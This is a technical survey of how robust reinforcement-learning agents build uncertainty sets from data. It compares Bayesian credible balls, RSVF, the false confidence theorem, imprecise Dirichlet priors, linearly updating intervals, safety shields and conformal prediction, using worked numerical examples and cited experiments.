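### A credible ball from posterior samples

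For each state-action pair, the agent draws many next-state distributions from the posterior and averages them to get a centre. It then measures the L1 distance from the centre to each sample. The radius is the smallest of these distances that leaves at most a fraction δ/(SA) of the samples outside. This splits the allowed error probability δ equally among the pairs.

These balls together contain the true model with posterior probability at least 1 − δ, so the robust values are lower bounds for all policies at once with the same probability.

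The proof assumes that sampling error is negligible, and keeping it negligible takes more samples as the number of state-action pairs grows. One of Petrik and Russell's test problems has 20 states and two actions, so at the 90% level each of the 40 pairs may leave out only 0.25% of the posterior. They draw 1,000 samples per pair, so the radius depends on the two or three most distant samples.

In the shared example, the 90% credible ball has a radius of about 0.50. Its lower bound on the third state's probability is 0.46 − 0.25 = 0.21, compared with 0.03 for the Weissman ball.

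### Protecting one value function

The third state's probability exceeds 0.288 with 90% posterior probability, so the posterior supports a better lower bound than the credible ball gives. The ball's figure is lower because its bounds hold for every value function at once.

Petrik and Russell argue that this protection is unnecessary. Unlike containment, their weaker condition for a valid bound involves only the robust value function that the agent finally computes. Once the data are fixed, that function is a fixed list of numbers. It is therefore enough for the bound to hold with 90% probability for each value function separately, rather than for all of them simultaneously.

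The order of "for all" and "with probability" greatly affects how large the set has to be. If the posterior is a normal distribution, then for any fixed value function, the 10% posterior quantile of the expected next value lies 1.28 standard deviations below its mean. An ellipsoid that extends 1.28 standard deviations in every direction gives exactly this bound for every value function. With three next states, this ellipsoid contains only 56% of the posterior, and one that contains 90% has to extend 2.15 standard deviations. With 20 next states, an ellipsoid that contains 90% has to extend 5.2 standard deviations, about four times as far as the bound for each fixed value function requires, and the smaller ellipsoid contains less than a millionth of the posterior.

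For other posteriors, there may be no single set that does this. Petrik and Russell, citing a 2015 analysis by Vishal Gupta, explain that a set can be too small to give safe bounds if it is built by intersecting, over all value functions, the half-spaces of distributions whose expected value is at least the posterior quantile. They therefore build a set that gives safe bounds for a short list of value functions, and extend the list as needed.

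### The RSVF algorithm

Their algorithm is called RSVF, for "robustification with sensible value functions". For a state-action pair and a value function v, let g(v) be the largest number such that

Σ P*(s′ | s, a) v(s′) ≥ g(v) with posterior probability at least 1 − δ/(SA).

The agent can estimate g(v) by computing the expected next value under each posterior sample and sorting the results. The distributions p with Σ p(s′) v(s′) ≤ g(v) form the set K(v), which is the intersection of a half-space with the probability simplex.

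A set C(s, a) gives a safe bound for v exactly when it intersects K(v). If some p belongs to both, the minimum expected value over C(s, a) is at most the expected value under p, which is at most g(v), and the true expected value is at least g(v) with the required probability. If the two sets have no element in common, the minimum over C(s, a) is larger than g(v), so the bound is too likely to fail by the definition of g(v).

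With one value function, a single point in K(v) is enough. With several, RSVF uses a linear program to find the smallest L1 ball that touches all of their half-spaces. Petrik and Russell illustrate this on the shared example with the value functions (0, 0, 1) and (2, 1, 0), whose expected values have 10% posterior quantiles of about 0.29 and 0.55. One of the smallest balls that touch both half-spaces is centred at (0, 0.63, 0.37) with radius 0.16. The lowest expected values in this ball match the two quantiles, but every distribution in it gives the first state a probability of at most 0.08, even though that state was visited three times in ten. The ball has a posterior probability below 2% and excludes the true distribution.

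Each of the two bounds holds with 90% posterior probability. The first fails when the third state's probability is low and the second when it is high, so they never fail together, and the probability that both hold is only 80%. For a value function not on the list, the ball may give no protection. Every distribution in the ball gives the second state a probability of at least 0.55, but the true value is 0.2.

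The full algorithm repeats four steps:

1. Add the latest value function to the list. Russel and Petrik (2018), in *Tight Bayesian Ambiguity Sets for Robust MDPs*, an earlier workshop version, start with the optimal value function for the posterior mean.
2. For every state-action pair, find the smallest ball that touches the half-spaces of all the value functions on the list.
3. Solve the robust Bellman equation over these balls, which gives a new policy and a new robust value function.
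4. Stop if every pair's ball touches the half-space of the new value function. Otherwise return to the first step.

If RSVF stops, each ball touches the half-space of the final value function, so for each state-action pair the robust expected next value is at most the true one with posterior probability at least 1 − δ/(SA). By the union bound, this holds for all pairs together with probability at least 1 − δ, which is the weaker condition for a valid lower bound. The result covers the returned policy under the given rewards, so anyone who changes the rewards has to run the algorithm again.

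RSVF may never stop, because each new set of balls changes the value function that the balls have to protect. Petrik and Russell's implementation switches to credible balls after 100 rounds. They also suggest switching only the pairs that fail the test, but that would also change the robust value function, so the agent would have to test the other pairs again. Russel and Petrik note that the values never rise between rounds, and suggest stopping once they fall below the values from the credible balls.

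| Method | Lower bound on third state, 10 transitions | Same, 1,000 transitions |
|---|---|---|
| Weissman ball, one pair | 0.03 | 0.45 |
| Credible ball | 0.21 | 0.47 |
| RSVF, value function known | 0.29 | 0.48 |
| One-sided Clopper-Pearson, value function fixed in advance | 0.27 | 0.48 |

The method in the last row uses no prior. It puts the whole 10% error probability into one lower limit for one quantity, and its result is very close to RSVF's. Most of RSVF's advantage in this example therefore comes from needing a guarantee for only one value function, and the prior contributes little.

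### Why the argument fails over repeated data

The computed value function varies between data sets, and this variation can be correlated with the errors in the data. Petrik and Russell state that RSVF does not work when the guarantee has to hold over repeated data sets.

Suppose the agent in the shared example can bet on the third state or against it. The first bet gives the next states values (0, 0, 1) and the second gives them (1, 1, 0). The agent computes a 90% posterior lower bound for each bet and takes the one with the higher bound. The third state's true probability is 0.5, so both bets have an expected value of 0.5.

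After ten transitions, the bound for betting on the third state is above 0.5 if that state came up at least eight times, which happens in 5.5% of data sets. The bound for betting against it is too high if the state came up at most three times, which happens in 17.2%. In both cases the agent chooses the bet whose bound is too high. Its reported bound is therefore wrong in 22.7% of data sets, although the bound's posterior probability of holding is 90% in every data set.

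More data bring the two separate failure rates close to 10%. After 1,000 transitions they are 9.7% and 10.9%, but whenever one of the bounds fails, the agent still picks it, so its overall failure rate is 20.6%. This does not contradict the posterior claim, because that claim averages over models drawn from the prior. For instance, if the third state's probability is 0.9, the agent will bet on that state, and the bound is too high in only about 8% of data sets.

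A union bound over the two bets would restore the guarantee by allowing each a 5% chance of failure. But the number of possible bets on sets of next states doubles with each extra state, and a union bound over all of them brings back the large radius of the Weissman ball.

### What the experiments test

Petrik and Russell first tested a single update. One state led to five others with values 1 to 5, the prior was uniform, and each method had to give a 95% lower bound on the expected next value. Over 200 simulated data sets, RSVF's bound was too high about 5% of the time. The bounds from the Hoeffding sets (Weissman balls) and the credible balls were never too high, so these sets were wider than necessary. Using the posterior mean alone gave the most accurate estimates but no useful safety guarantee.

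This experiment confirms that RSVF meets its target when the assumptions hold. It can't reveal the problem with repeated data, because the experimenters fixed the value function in advance. They also drew the true distribution from the prior, so the experiment doesn't show what happens if the prior is poor.

In complete decision problems, none of the robust methods failed. On RiverSwim, with a uniform prior and 100 simulated data sets, the credible balls improved only slightly on the Hoeffding sets, while RSVF gave a much tighter bound. The comparison somewhat favored the Hoeffding sets because Petrik and Russell treated any transition absent from the data as impossible, which makes the sets smaller but can exclude the truth.

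In the other problem, a manager decides when to treat an invasive species, and the prior encodes a model of population growth. The credible balls benefited from this prior, but RSVF did better still, and in the workshop version its bounds were almost twice as tight as those from the credible balls. Russel and Petrik attribute the absence of failures to the union bound over states, the approximate construction of each set, and rectangularity. These sources of slack may also hide the effect of choosing the value function from the data, so a zero failure rate on two problems is weak evidence that the effect is harmless.

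Another option is to keep a set that contains the truth and change its shape. *Optimizing Norm-Bounded Weighted Ambiguity Sets for Robust MDPs* (Russel, Behzadian and Petrik, 2019) gives each next state a weight in the distance, with higher weights for states whose values are far from the middle of the range. This makes the set narrow where errors would affect the value most and wide elsewhere. The agent recomputes the radius from the posterior samples, so the set remains a credible region and its guarantee holds for every value function.

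On RiverSwim, with 100 samples per state-action pair and a 95% level, the weights raised the guaranteed return of credible L1 sets from 2,278 to 21,591. For Hoeffding L1 sets, the guaranteed return rose only from 490 to 655, but it rose from 490 to 7,156 for Hoeffding sets that limit the largest single error in a probability instead of the sum of errors. The theorems for the Hoeffding versions treat the weights as fixed, so their guarantee doesn't apply if an agent computes its weights from the same data. The posterior guarantee still holds in that case.

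### How often credible regions are right

If the true model is drawn from the agent's prior and the data are drawn from that model, a 90% credible region contains the true model with probability at least 90%, given any data set and therefore also on average. This guarantee holds exactly at any sample size, but few environments are drawn from a known distribution over models.

For a fixed model, the main result is the Bernstein-von Mises theorem. As data accumulate, the posterior approaches a normal distribution whose spread matches the random variation of the estimate, so the coverage of a credible region approaches its stated level. The theorem requires a fixed number of parameters and a prior that doesn't rule out the truth. In its usual form, it also requires the truth to lie away from the edge of the parameter space. A next-state distribution that gives any state zero probability lies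 on that edge, and most state-action pairs in a large environment have such a distribution.

Suppose there are 100 possible next states, the prior is uniform, and one action always leads to the same state. After 100 transitions, the posterior mean still gives the other 99 states a combined probability of 49.5%. If those states are worth 1 and the real destination is worth 0, the 90% posterior lower bound on the expected value is 0.45, although the true value is 0. More data shrink the error, and after 10,000 transitions the bound is below 0.01. But the bound is above zero in every data set at every sample size, so its failure rate is 100%, and the credible ball also excludes the true distribution every time.

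The prior here is "uninformative" only about each distribution as a whole. It puts nearly all its probability on distributions under which the action can lead to many of the 100 states. Smaller values of α would better suit an environment where the action leads to only a few states, and the agent could also use a set of priors instead of choosing one.

### Stopping early

The posterior depends on the transitions the agent has seen, not on why it stopped collecting data. If the agent collects data until its credible region looks small enough, the region still has the stated posterior probability. Bayesian methods need no equivalent of a confidence sequence for this claim.

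For a fixed model, the chance that a repeatedly updated 90% credible interval ever excludes the truth can exceed 10%. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin, starts from a uniform prior, and recomputes the interval after every toss, leaving 5% of the posterior in each tail. The interval excludes 0.5 if the first four tosses agree, which has probability 12.5%. By the seventh toss, the chance that some interval has excluded 0.5 is 18.8%. This chance approaches 100% as the tosses continue, as it does with ordinary confidence intervals.

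The two claims agree once we average over coins. If the coins' biases are drawn from the uniform prior, most of the coins that give four matching tosses are biased. Someone who stops at four heads and declares the coin biased towards heads will be wrong one time in 32. Someone who knows that the coin came from a mint should not use that prior.

### The false confidence theorem

*Satellite Conjunction Analysis and the False Confidence Theorem* (Balch, Martin and Ferson, 2017) criticizes the use of posterior probabilities as safety guarantees. It considers operators who estimate the paths of two satellites and move one if the posterior probability of a collision is too high. If the position error is ten times the combined size of the satellites, the posterior probability of a safe pass is at least 99.5% whatever the measurements show. The posterior is so spread out that little of it can fall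 in the small region where the satellites collide, so worse data make the satellites look safer.

Lowering the alarm threshold doesn't solve the problem. Balch and colleagues consider a NASA team that treats any probability above 0.00044 as high risk. In their calculation, this threshold detects 91% of head-on collisions when the error is ten times the combined size and 65% when it is twenty times. Above about 34 times, it detects none, because the computed probability can no longer reach the threshold.

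Their theorem shows that this problem arises whenever the posterior has a bounded density. For any true parameter value θ, any level 1 − α and any probability p below 1, there is a set of parameter values that excludes θ but receives posterior probability of at least 1 − α in at least a fraction p of data sets.

To prove this, we choose a height that the posterior density stays below with probability p, then draw a region around the true parameter θ small enough that its volume times this height is α. In a fraction p of data sets, the region has posterior probability at most α, so the set of all values outside it has posterior probability at least 1 − α even though it does not contain θ.

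In the shared example, the claim that the third state's probability lies outside the range 0.49 to 0.51 is false. The posterior still gives this claim a probability of at least 94%, whichever ten transitions are observed.

False confidence is not always considered a defect. A commenter on the forum post *The false confidence theorem and Bayesian reasoning* compares the proof to drawing a tiny circle around a bullet hole, since before the shot it was reasonable to expect the bullet to land outside that circle. The commenter also thinks it is right to assign a low probability of collision to two satellites one knows nothing about, because few pairs ever collide. *False confidence, non-additive beliefs, and valid statistical inference* (2016) accepts that false confidence is no concern if the prior describes genuine information and one judges the method by its average performance over that prior.

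Martin (2025), in *Possibilistic inferential models*, rejects the objection that the theorem affects only trivial claims. He argues that a small set can contain the truth, so the size of a set shouldn't determine how reliable an inference about it is. But the theorem shows only that affected claims exist, not which ones they are. *Which statistical hypotheses are afflicted with false confidence?* (2024) treats this as a limitation and looks for ways to identify them.

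The theorem matters for planning because the value of a policy is a non-linear function of many transition probabilities. Carmichael and Williams (2018), in *An exposition of the false confidence theorem*, find the most extreme cases in such functions. In one example, they estimate the product of two unknown numbers, whose true values are 10 and 1, from a single observation of each. The range from 4 to 16 contains the true product but received less than half of the posterior probability in essentially every simulated data set.

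A small planning problem has the same structure. An agent walks past 20 doors and wins if any of them opens. It has tried each door ten times without success. With a uniform prior on each door's chance of opening, there is a 90% posterior probability that the plan succeeds at least 73% of the time. In fact none of the doors can open, so the plan's true chance of success is zero. The bound always fails, because ten tries at each door would always produce the same data.

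The agent would get the 73% from the percentile criterion, which Delage and Mannor proposed for decision problems in 2010. It ranks policies by the value they exceed with posterior probability 1 − δ. Finding the best policy by this criterion is NP-hard, so Petrik and Russell use RSVF to maximise a lower bound on it. In the door problem that lower bound is much safer, at 0.9% instead of 73%, because it is computed by splitting the error budget among the doors and taking the worst case for all of them together. Clopper-Pearson intervals have a lower limit of 0 for every door, so they give the correct bound of 0.

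The problem here comes from combining the priors. Together, the uniform priors for the doors imply, before any data arrive, that the plan fails on average only about once in a million walks, even though each prior looks cautious by itself. Cunen, Hjort and Schweder (2020), in *Confidence in confidence distributions!*, diagnose the satellite problem the same way, since a vague prior on positions is highly informative about distance. They propose a confidence distribution for the distance, which looks like a posterior but has correct coverage over repeated data. In their simulation of two satellites that barely collide, it gave more than 95% confidence in a safe pass in only 5% of data sets, while the Bayesian calculation did so increasingly often as the noise increased.

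Martin, Balch and Ferson (2021), in *Response to the comment Confidence in confidence distributions!*, reply that this works only for one-sided claims, such as "the distance is below 2". When the true distance is 2, a confidence distribution tends to give high confidence to the false claim that the distance is below 1.5 or above 2.5. They get reliable inferences about all claims by combining coverage with a nested structure. A single confidence region is trivially nested. If one accepts a claim only when it holds for every parameter value in the region, one can accept a false claim only when the region misses the true value, which happens in at most a fraction δ of data sets.

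A robust agent with a confidence region reasons in this way, since it relies on a value only if it achieves that value under every model in the set. Balch and colleagues' solution for satellites works the same way. Operators draw an ellipsoid around each satellite's estimated position and move one of the satellites if the ellipsoids overlap. An agent with a credible region also checks every model, but its failure rate over repeated data depends on how well the prior suits the environment.

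### Credible sets in recent work

Recent papers mostly use ordinary credible regions and look for a small space to build them in. In *Bayesian Ambiguity Contraction-based Adaptive Robust Markov Decision Processes for Adversarial Surveillance Missions* (2025), each location that an aircraft may visit has one threat type from a fixed list. The agent keeps the types that remain plausible under its posterior and converts them into sets of transition models. It then takes the smallest rectangular set that contains these sets and plans with the robust Bellman equation. As observations rule out threat types, the sets shrink and the policy becomes less cautious.

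*Bayesian distributionally robust variational inequalities* (2025) places its region over the weights of a fixed mixture of distributions. The number of weights stays the same as the data grow, whereas sets built on the observed samples usually gain a dimension with each new observation. A Bayesian region over listed types or mixtures requires the truth to be among them, because the posterior gives no probability to a model the prior excludes.

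*Bayesian Risk-averse Model Predictive Control with Consistency and Stability Guarantees* (2025) uses credible intervals for the parameters of a control system and recomputes them as data arrive. To prove that the controller is stable, it considers sets that can only shrink over time, each lying inside the one before. If one of these sets excludes the true parameters, all later sets do too, whereas an ordinary credible region can readmit them when later data support it.

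## Sets of priors: the imprecise Dirichlet model and updated intervals

A single prior can encode a strong opinion that nobody holds, as the uniform prior did in the example with 100 possible next states. An agent with no reason to prefer one prior can start with many, update each on the data by Bayes' rule, and keep all the posteriors. This is the usual way to build a credal set in imprecise probability.

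### The imprecise Dirichlet model

The best-known model of this kind comes from Walley's 1996 paper *Inferences from Multinomial Data*. Its example problem is to find the probability that the next marble drawn from a bag with unknown contents will be red.

Write a Dirichlet prior's parameters as α(j) = s × t(j), where the numbers t(j) add up to 1. Then t is the prior's average distribution, and s is its strength, measured in observations. Walley fixes s and admits every possible t. If n(j) of n transitions led to state j, a single prior from this set gives the next transition a probability of (n(j) + s t(j))/(n + s) of leading there. Since t(j) can be anything between 0 and 1, the set as a whole gives the interval from

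n(j)/(n + s) to (n(j) + s)/(n + s).

Before any data arrive, the probability of state j is t(j), so its interval runs from 0 to 1 for any s. If one of six marbles drawn was red and s = 2, the interval for red runs from 1/8 to 3/8. In the shared example, again with s = 2, the third state's interval is 5/12 to 7/12 after ten transitions and 0.499 to 0.501 after 1,000.

The number of possible next states does not appear in the formula. After 100 transitions, the agent whose action always led to the same state therefore gives the other 99 states a combined probability of at most 2/102, or about 2%, compared with 49.5% under the uniform prior. Bernard (2006) points out in *The Imprecise Dirichlet Model* that a set of priors also distinguishes having no data from having balanced data. With two outcomes, the usual single priors give each a probability of 1/2 both before any data and after 100 observations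 of each. The set of priors gives each an interval of 0 to 1 before any data and 0.495 to 0.505 after those observations.

Planning with this set is cheap. Every distribution in it is a mixture, with weight n/(n + s) on the observed frequencies and weight s/(n + s) on an arbitrary distribution. The opponent puts all of the arbitrary part on the worst next state, so the lowest expected value is

(n × average value observed + s × lowest value) / (n + s).

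It is as if the agent had seen s more transitions, all of them to the worst state.

### Choosing s

The interval's width is s/(n + s), so s is the number of observations needed to halve the initial width. *Imprecise-Probabilistic Foundations of Statistics* (Martin, 2022) describes s as a learning rate. With s close to 0, a single transition convinces the agent that the same state will always follow, while in the limit of infinite s the agent never learns anything.

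Walley suggested a value of s between 1 and 2, according to *Practical Robust Estimators for the Imprecise Dirichlet Model* (2009). Bernard favours 2 when there are many categories but considers the question unsettled. *A robust Bayesian approach to modelling epistemic uncertainty in common-cause failure models* (2013) concludes that with s = 2 the model learns too fast about events that have never occurred. After 1,000 transitions, for example, the model's upper bound on an unseen state's probability is 0.002, but a state with probability 0.003 has about a 5% chance of staying unseen that long.

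### Why the interval is so narrow

The interval from 5/12 to 7/12 is much narrower than the Clopper-Pearson interval for the same data, which runs from 0.17 to 0.83, because the first interval measures only how much the probability of the next transition depends on the choice of prior. Each prior leads to a posterior spread over many values of the underlying chance, but the interval includes only the posterior means. At the lower end, the posterior for the third state's chance is Beta(5, 7), which has a mean of 5/12 but 10% of its mass below 0.24.

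The interval's width therefore shrinks roughly as 1/n, while sampling error shrinks only as 1/√n, so its coverage falls as data accumulate. If the true chance is 0.5, the interval contains it in 66% of data sets with ten transitions, 8% with 1,000 and 0.2% with a million. For the whole distribution (0.3, 0.2, 0.5), coverage is 23% with ten transitions and 0.3% with 1,000.

A set of priors can give a coverage guarantee if the agent uses it to bound the chance itself. To do this, the agent finds the 10% posterior quantile under each prior and keeps the lowest. For the third state, this gives 0.24 with s = 2 and 0.27 with s = 1, the latter being exactly the one-sided Clopper-Pearson limit. Bernard reports a general result of this kind that Walley published in 2002. With two outcomes and s = 1, one-sided and equal-tailed statements about the chance are valid over repeated data under any "monotone"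 stopping rule, meaning that an experimenter who would stop at some pair of counts would also stop at any larger counts. Stopping after ten trials or after two failures meets this condition, but stopping when the results look good does not.

### Is coverage the right standard?

Defenders of the model do not consider the low coverage a defect, because the interval describes a state of belief. Bernard interprets the interval's endpoints as betting rates. An agent with the interval 5/12 to 7/12 would pay up to 5/12 for a ticket worth 1 if the third state comes next, and would sell it for 7/12 or more. If the agent updates every prior by Bayes' rule, no combination of bets at these rates can guarantee it a loss.

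On this view, coverage is the wrong standard because it depends on data the agent might have seen but did not. Bernard gives the example of testing whether the chance of success exceeds 1/2 after eight successes and two failures. The usual p-value is 0.055 if the experimenter had planned ten trials and 0.020 if they had planned to stop at the second failure. At the 5% level, the same ten results are significant under the second plan but not the first, even though the plan had no effect on them. Denœux, in *Statistical estimation and prediction using belief functions*, also objects that a confidence level is not conditional on the observed sample.

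Yet Denœux also provides a reply in *Constructing Belief Functions from Sample Data Using Multinomial Confidence Regions* (2006), which likewise treats belief as subjective. He starts from the principle that someone who knows the proportions of colours in an urn should adopt them as degrees of belief. Someone with only a sample knows less, so their beliefs should usually commit them to less. He therefore requires that, in at least a fraction 1 − α of samples, the lower probability of every event is no higher than its true probability. He does this by deriving the beliefs from simultaneous confidence intervals. With α = 0.1 and one of the large-sample formulas he considers, the third state's lower probability is about 0.22 after ten transitions and 0.47 after 1,000. *Frequency-Calibrated Belief Functions* reviews other constructions that aim at long-run guarantees.

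The reply is more persuasive for planning than for a single bet, because a policy may depend on the same unknown chance many times. Suppose a plan succeeds if the agent reaches the third state at least once in two tries. If the agent uses the lower limit of 5/12 for each try, as in the robust Bellman equation, the success probability is 1 − (7/12)², or about 0.66. But the lowest probability under the agent's own posteriors is about 0.64, because if the chance is low, it is low on both tries. The interval describes beliefs about a single transition, so reusing it for each try can overstate the success probability those beliefs support, even for someone who rejects coverage as a standard.

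### Linearly updating intervals

Sets of priors can also express partial knowledge, such as an engineer's estimate that an action works 80% to 90% of the time. Suilen, Parker and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Anytime Learning of Markov Decision Processes*, use an updating rule of this kind to learn interval models. Each transition has a prior interval [l, u] and two prior strengths, one low and one high. After N visits to the state-action pair, k of which led to the state in question, the new limits are

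(m l + k)/(m + N) and (m u + k)/(m + N).

The weight m is the high strength if the data agree with the prior and the low strength if they conflict. The data conflict with the lower limits if any next state's observed frequency is below its lower limit, and with the upper limits if any frequency is above its upper limit. Both strengths then increase by N. With the prior interval [0, 1] and a single strength s, the formula reduces to Walley's.

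For example, suppose the engineer's action has prior strengths of 5 and 10 and a prior interval of [0.1, 0.2] for failure, which is [0.8, 0.9] for success. If the action works 17 times in 20, the data agree with the prior, so the update uses strength 10 and the interval for success narrows to [0.83, 0.87]. If it works only 8 times in 20, the data conflict with the prior, so the update uses strength 5 and the interval moves to [0.48, 0.50].

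The interval is narrow even though the data have just contradicted it, because Suilen and colleagues test all next states together. When there are only two next states, both limits always use the same strength, so the interval narrows with every update. With three or more, a conflict can widen it. The 2013 paper on common-cause failures describes a version that tests each limit separately. In that version, only the lower limit for success uses the low strength, which gives [0.48, 0.57], and the extra width reflects the conflict.

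If the environment stays fixed, the intervals converge to the true probabilities, but they can exclude those probabilities along the way. For example, if the engineer's action keeps working exactly 40% of the time, the interval after 1,000 trials is [0.4020, 0.4025], just above the true value. Suilen and colleagues also prove that the lower limits stay above zero and that at least one valid distribution always fits within the intervals, so the agent can compute a robust policy at any time.

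Without prior knowledge, they use the interval [0.0001, 0.9999] with strengths of 5 and 10. The table shows the result for the third state in the shared example if the agent processes all the transitions in one update.

| Method | Interval, 10 transitions | Interval, 1,000 transitions | Coverage, 10 transitions | Coverage, 1,000 transitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imprecise Dirichlet model, s = 2 | 0.417 to 0.583 | 0.499 to 0.501 | 65.6% | 7.6% |
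| Linearly updating intervals | 0.250 to 0.750 | 0.495 to 0.505 | 96.5% | 22.4% |
| Clopper-Pearson, one look | 0.170 to 0.830 | 0.466 to 0.534 | at least 96.7% | at least 96.7% |

The high strength of 10 makes the updated intervals cautious at first, but that caution wears off faster than the sampling error does.

*Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments* (2024) also uses the method. It acknowledges that the learned model need not include the true one, but describes the intervals as tighter and still sound in experiments. However, it sets the prior strength to 0, which makes both limits in the formula above equal to k/N, so the interval is just the observed frequency.

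### Experiments with fixed and changing environments

Suilen and colleagues alternate between computing a robust policy and exploring with an optimistic one. They compared their method with point estimates, Hoeffding intervals and a version of UCRL2 that plans for the worst case, on six problems with 100 repetitions each. On every problem, the linearly updating intervals were the first to produce an optimal policy, though Hoeffding intervals did about as well on two. The robust values from all three interval methods were usually below what the policies achieved, while point estimates often gave values that were too high.

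In one problem, the agent must get through a chain of 30 states. Its three actions move it forward with probability 0.95, 0.05 and 0.5, and otherwise return it to the start. Early bad luck led the agent to choose wrong actions under all three interval methods. It recovered within about 100 runs through the chain with the linearly updating and Hoeffding intervals, but took more than 100,000 with UCRL2.

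The comparison with Hoeffding intervals needs some caution because the paper's formula for them divides the half-width by the number of transitions in the model, instead of dividing the allowed error probability by that number. If the experiments used the formula as printed, those intervals were much too narrow for their stated guarantee to hold.

To handle a changing environment, Suilen and colleagues capped the prior strengths so that old data gradually lose their influence. They tested this on the chain by swapping the action probabilities after 100 to 100,000 runs. Only the linearly updating intervals led to optimal policies both before and after the swap, and these intervals adapted faster with a lower cap. The researchers left out Hoeffding intervals because their guarantee assumes a fixed distribution.

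The ceiling makes the width even less informative. Suppose a pair has two next states, the agent updates after every ten transitions, and both strengths stop at 100. Each update then divides the interval's width by at least 1.1, so after 100 updates the interval is narrower than 0.0001. But its position depends mainly on about the last hundred transitions, so for a true chance of 0.5 it still varies by about 0.035. The agent can follow a change, but it can't use the width to judge how wrong it might be.

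### Three estimators inside a safety shield

A shield is a filter that blocks actions whose estimated risk is too high. In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) build shields from estimated models while an agent learns, and compare three estimators: smoothed point estimates, Hoeffding intervals with δ = 0.1, and linearly updating intervals with strengths of 5 and 10. By default, the shield allows an action if the agent can then stay safe for 100 steps with probability at least 95% in the worst model within the intervals. If no action meets this threshold, the shield allows those within one percentage point of the safest. The program recomputes the shield every 1,000 episodes. In 5% of steps, the agent ignores the shield and acts at random, because otherwise it might never collect the data needed to learn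 that a blocked action is safe.

The experiments used five environments with 202 to 2,000 states and 100 runs per configuration. The table gives the final policy's average reward and probability of an unsafe episode for three of the environments.

| Shield | Avoiding another aircraft | Passing a predator | Flying near a gravity well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding intervals | 15.54, 8.2% | 6.33, 2.8% | −2.56, 0.0% |
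| Linearly updating intervals | 14.89, 8.3% | 5.27, 4.5% | 8.27, 3.9% |

Near the gravity well, the Hoeffding shield was so cautious that the agent's average reward was negative. The linearly updating intervals gave a higher reward and kept the risk below 5%. A shield built with the true probabilities gave a reward of 19.86 with a risk of 4.5%, while an agent without a shield got 30.35 but was unsafe in 99.2% of episodes. In the predator problem, however, Hoeffding intervals gave a higher reward and a lower risk. Point estimates did poorly there because the agent rarely left the area around its starting position.

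Cautious estimates did not always produce safer policies either. In the aircraft problem, the shield kept the agent on a familiar but mediocre route because the alternatives had wide intervals. The shield also had to use its fallback rule most of the time, which helps explain how the final risk could exceed 5%.

For a fixed data set, Galesloot and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, any action their shield allows leaves the agent a way to stay as safe as the threshold requires. The theorem assumes that a safe enough action always exists, and its proof depends on the intervals containing the true model. An agent that uses linearly updating intervals loses this guarantee. Even the Hoeffding intervals do not strictly provide it in the adaptive experiments, because the program reuses the whole of δ at every update and centres the intervals on smoothed estimates instead of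 observed frequencies.

A simple case shows the size of the trade-off. Suppose an action either causes an immediate crash or leaves the agent permanently safe, the shield's limit is a 5% risk, and the agent has tried the action 10,000 times. With linearly updating intervals, the shield allows the action if the observed crash rate is at most 4.9%. If the true risk is just over 5%, the shield therefore wrongly allows the action in about a third of data sets. With Hoeffding intervals that share δ = 0.1 among 2,000 transitions, the shield allows the action only if the observed rate is at most 2.7%, so it would almost never make this mistake. But it would also block an action that crashes 4% of the time until the agent had tried it about 53,000 times.

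Most of that delay comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which is loose for rare events. With the same error budget and 400 crashes in 10,000 tries, the Clopper-Pearson upper limit is 4.85%, low enough to allow the action. If Hoeffding intervals are too cautious, an agent could switch to a tighter guaranteed interval before resorting to one without a guarantee. If it recomputes its shield as it learns, it could use a confidence sequence instead.

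## Conformal prediction around a learned dynamics model

The sets described so far need repeated visits to the same state-action pair, or formulas and priors that link different pairs. A robot with a camera may never receive the same image twice, and engineers usually model its dynamics with a neural network that has no simple formula. Conformal prediction can bound such a model's prediction error without assuming that the model is accurate. It needs transitions that the model was not trained on, and it assumes that future transitions will resemble them.

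The bound applies to the next state, so a conformal set contains possible next states. A further step is needed to turn this into a credal set, which contains possible next-state distributions.

### Split conformal prediction

Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, begin with the simplest version, which splits the data in two:

1. Train a model on one part of the data, then leave it fixed.
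2. For each of the n remaining transitions, the calibration data, compute a score that is large when the prediction is poor, such as the distance between the predicted and actual next states.
3. Sort the scores and let q be the kth smallest, where k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉ and the brackets mean rounding up. If k is larger than n, q is infinite.
4. For a new state and action, let C be the set of all next states whose score would be at most q.

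Suppose a model predicts a robot's position, and its errors on nine calibration transitions are 0.4, 0.5, 0.7, 0.9, 1.1, 1.2, 1.6, 2.1 and 3.0 cm. With α = 0.2, k is 8, so C is a disc of radius 2.1 cm around the next prediction. With α = 0.1, the radius is 3.0 cm. With α = 0.05, k is 10, and nine transitions are too few to give any bound.

The proof requires the n calibration scores and the new score to be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them would not change their joint distribution. If there are no ties, the new score is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to n + 1, and it is at most q exactly when its rank is at most k. This has probability k/(n + 1), which is at least 1 − α, and ties can only raise the coverage. In the example with α = 0.2, the set misses the next state only if the new error is one of the two largest out of ten. The proof holds however poor the model is,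 because a model with larger errors gets a larger q.

This guarantee is marginal coverage, an average over both the random calibration data and the random new transition.

### From a set of next states to a credal set

To turn C into a credal set, we keep every next-state distribution p that gives C a probability of at least 1 − ε. This is a single linear inequality, so the set is convex. The opponent puts as much probability as it can on the worst state outside C and the rest on the worst state inside, which makes the lowest expected value

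(1 − ε) × (lowest value in C) + ε × (lowest value anywhere).

The second term has a large effect over long horizons because it acts like the small chance of leaving permanently in Lobel and Parr's example. If a next state outside C could trap the agent without reward, a value of 100 at γ = 0.99 would fall to 50 for ε = 0.01 and to 9 for ε = 0.1.

The first term ignores how often each state in C occurs. Suppose a model in the shared example predicts (0.3, 0.2, 0.5), and the score is 1 minus the predicted probability of the state that occurred. After 1,000 transitions with α = 0.1, the 901st smallest score is 0.8, so C contains all three states and the lower bound on the third state's probability is 0. With α = 0.25, C contains only the first and third states, but the bound is still 0 because the first state could have all the probability. The Weissman ball gave a lower bound of 0.45 for the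 same data. Conformal sets are more useful when the next state is nearly determined and the main question is how far off the prediction will be.

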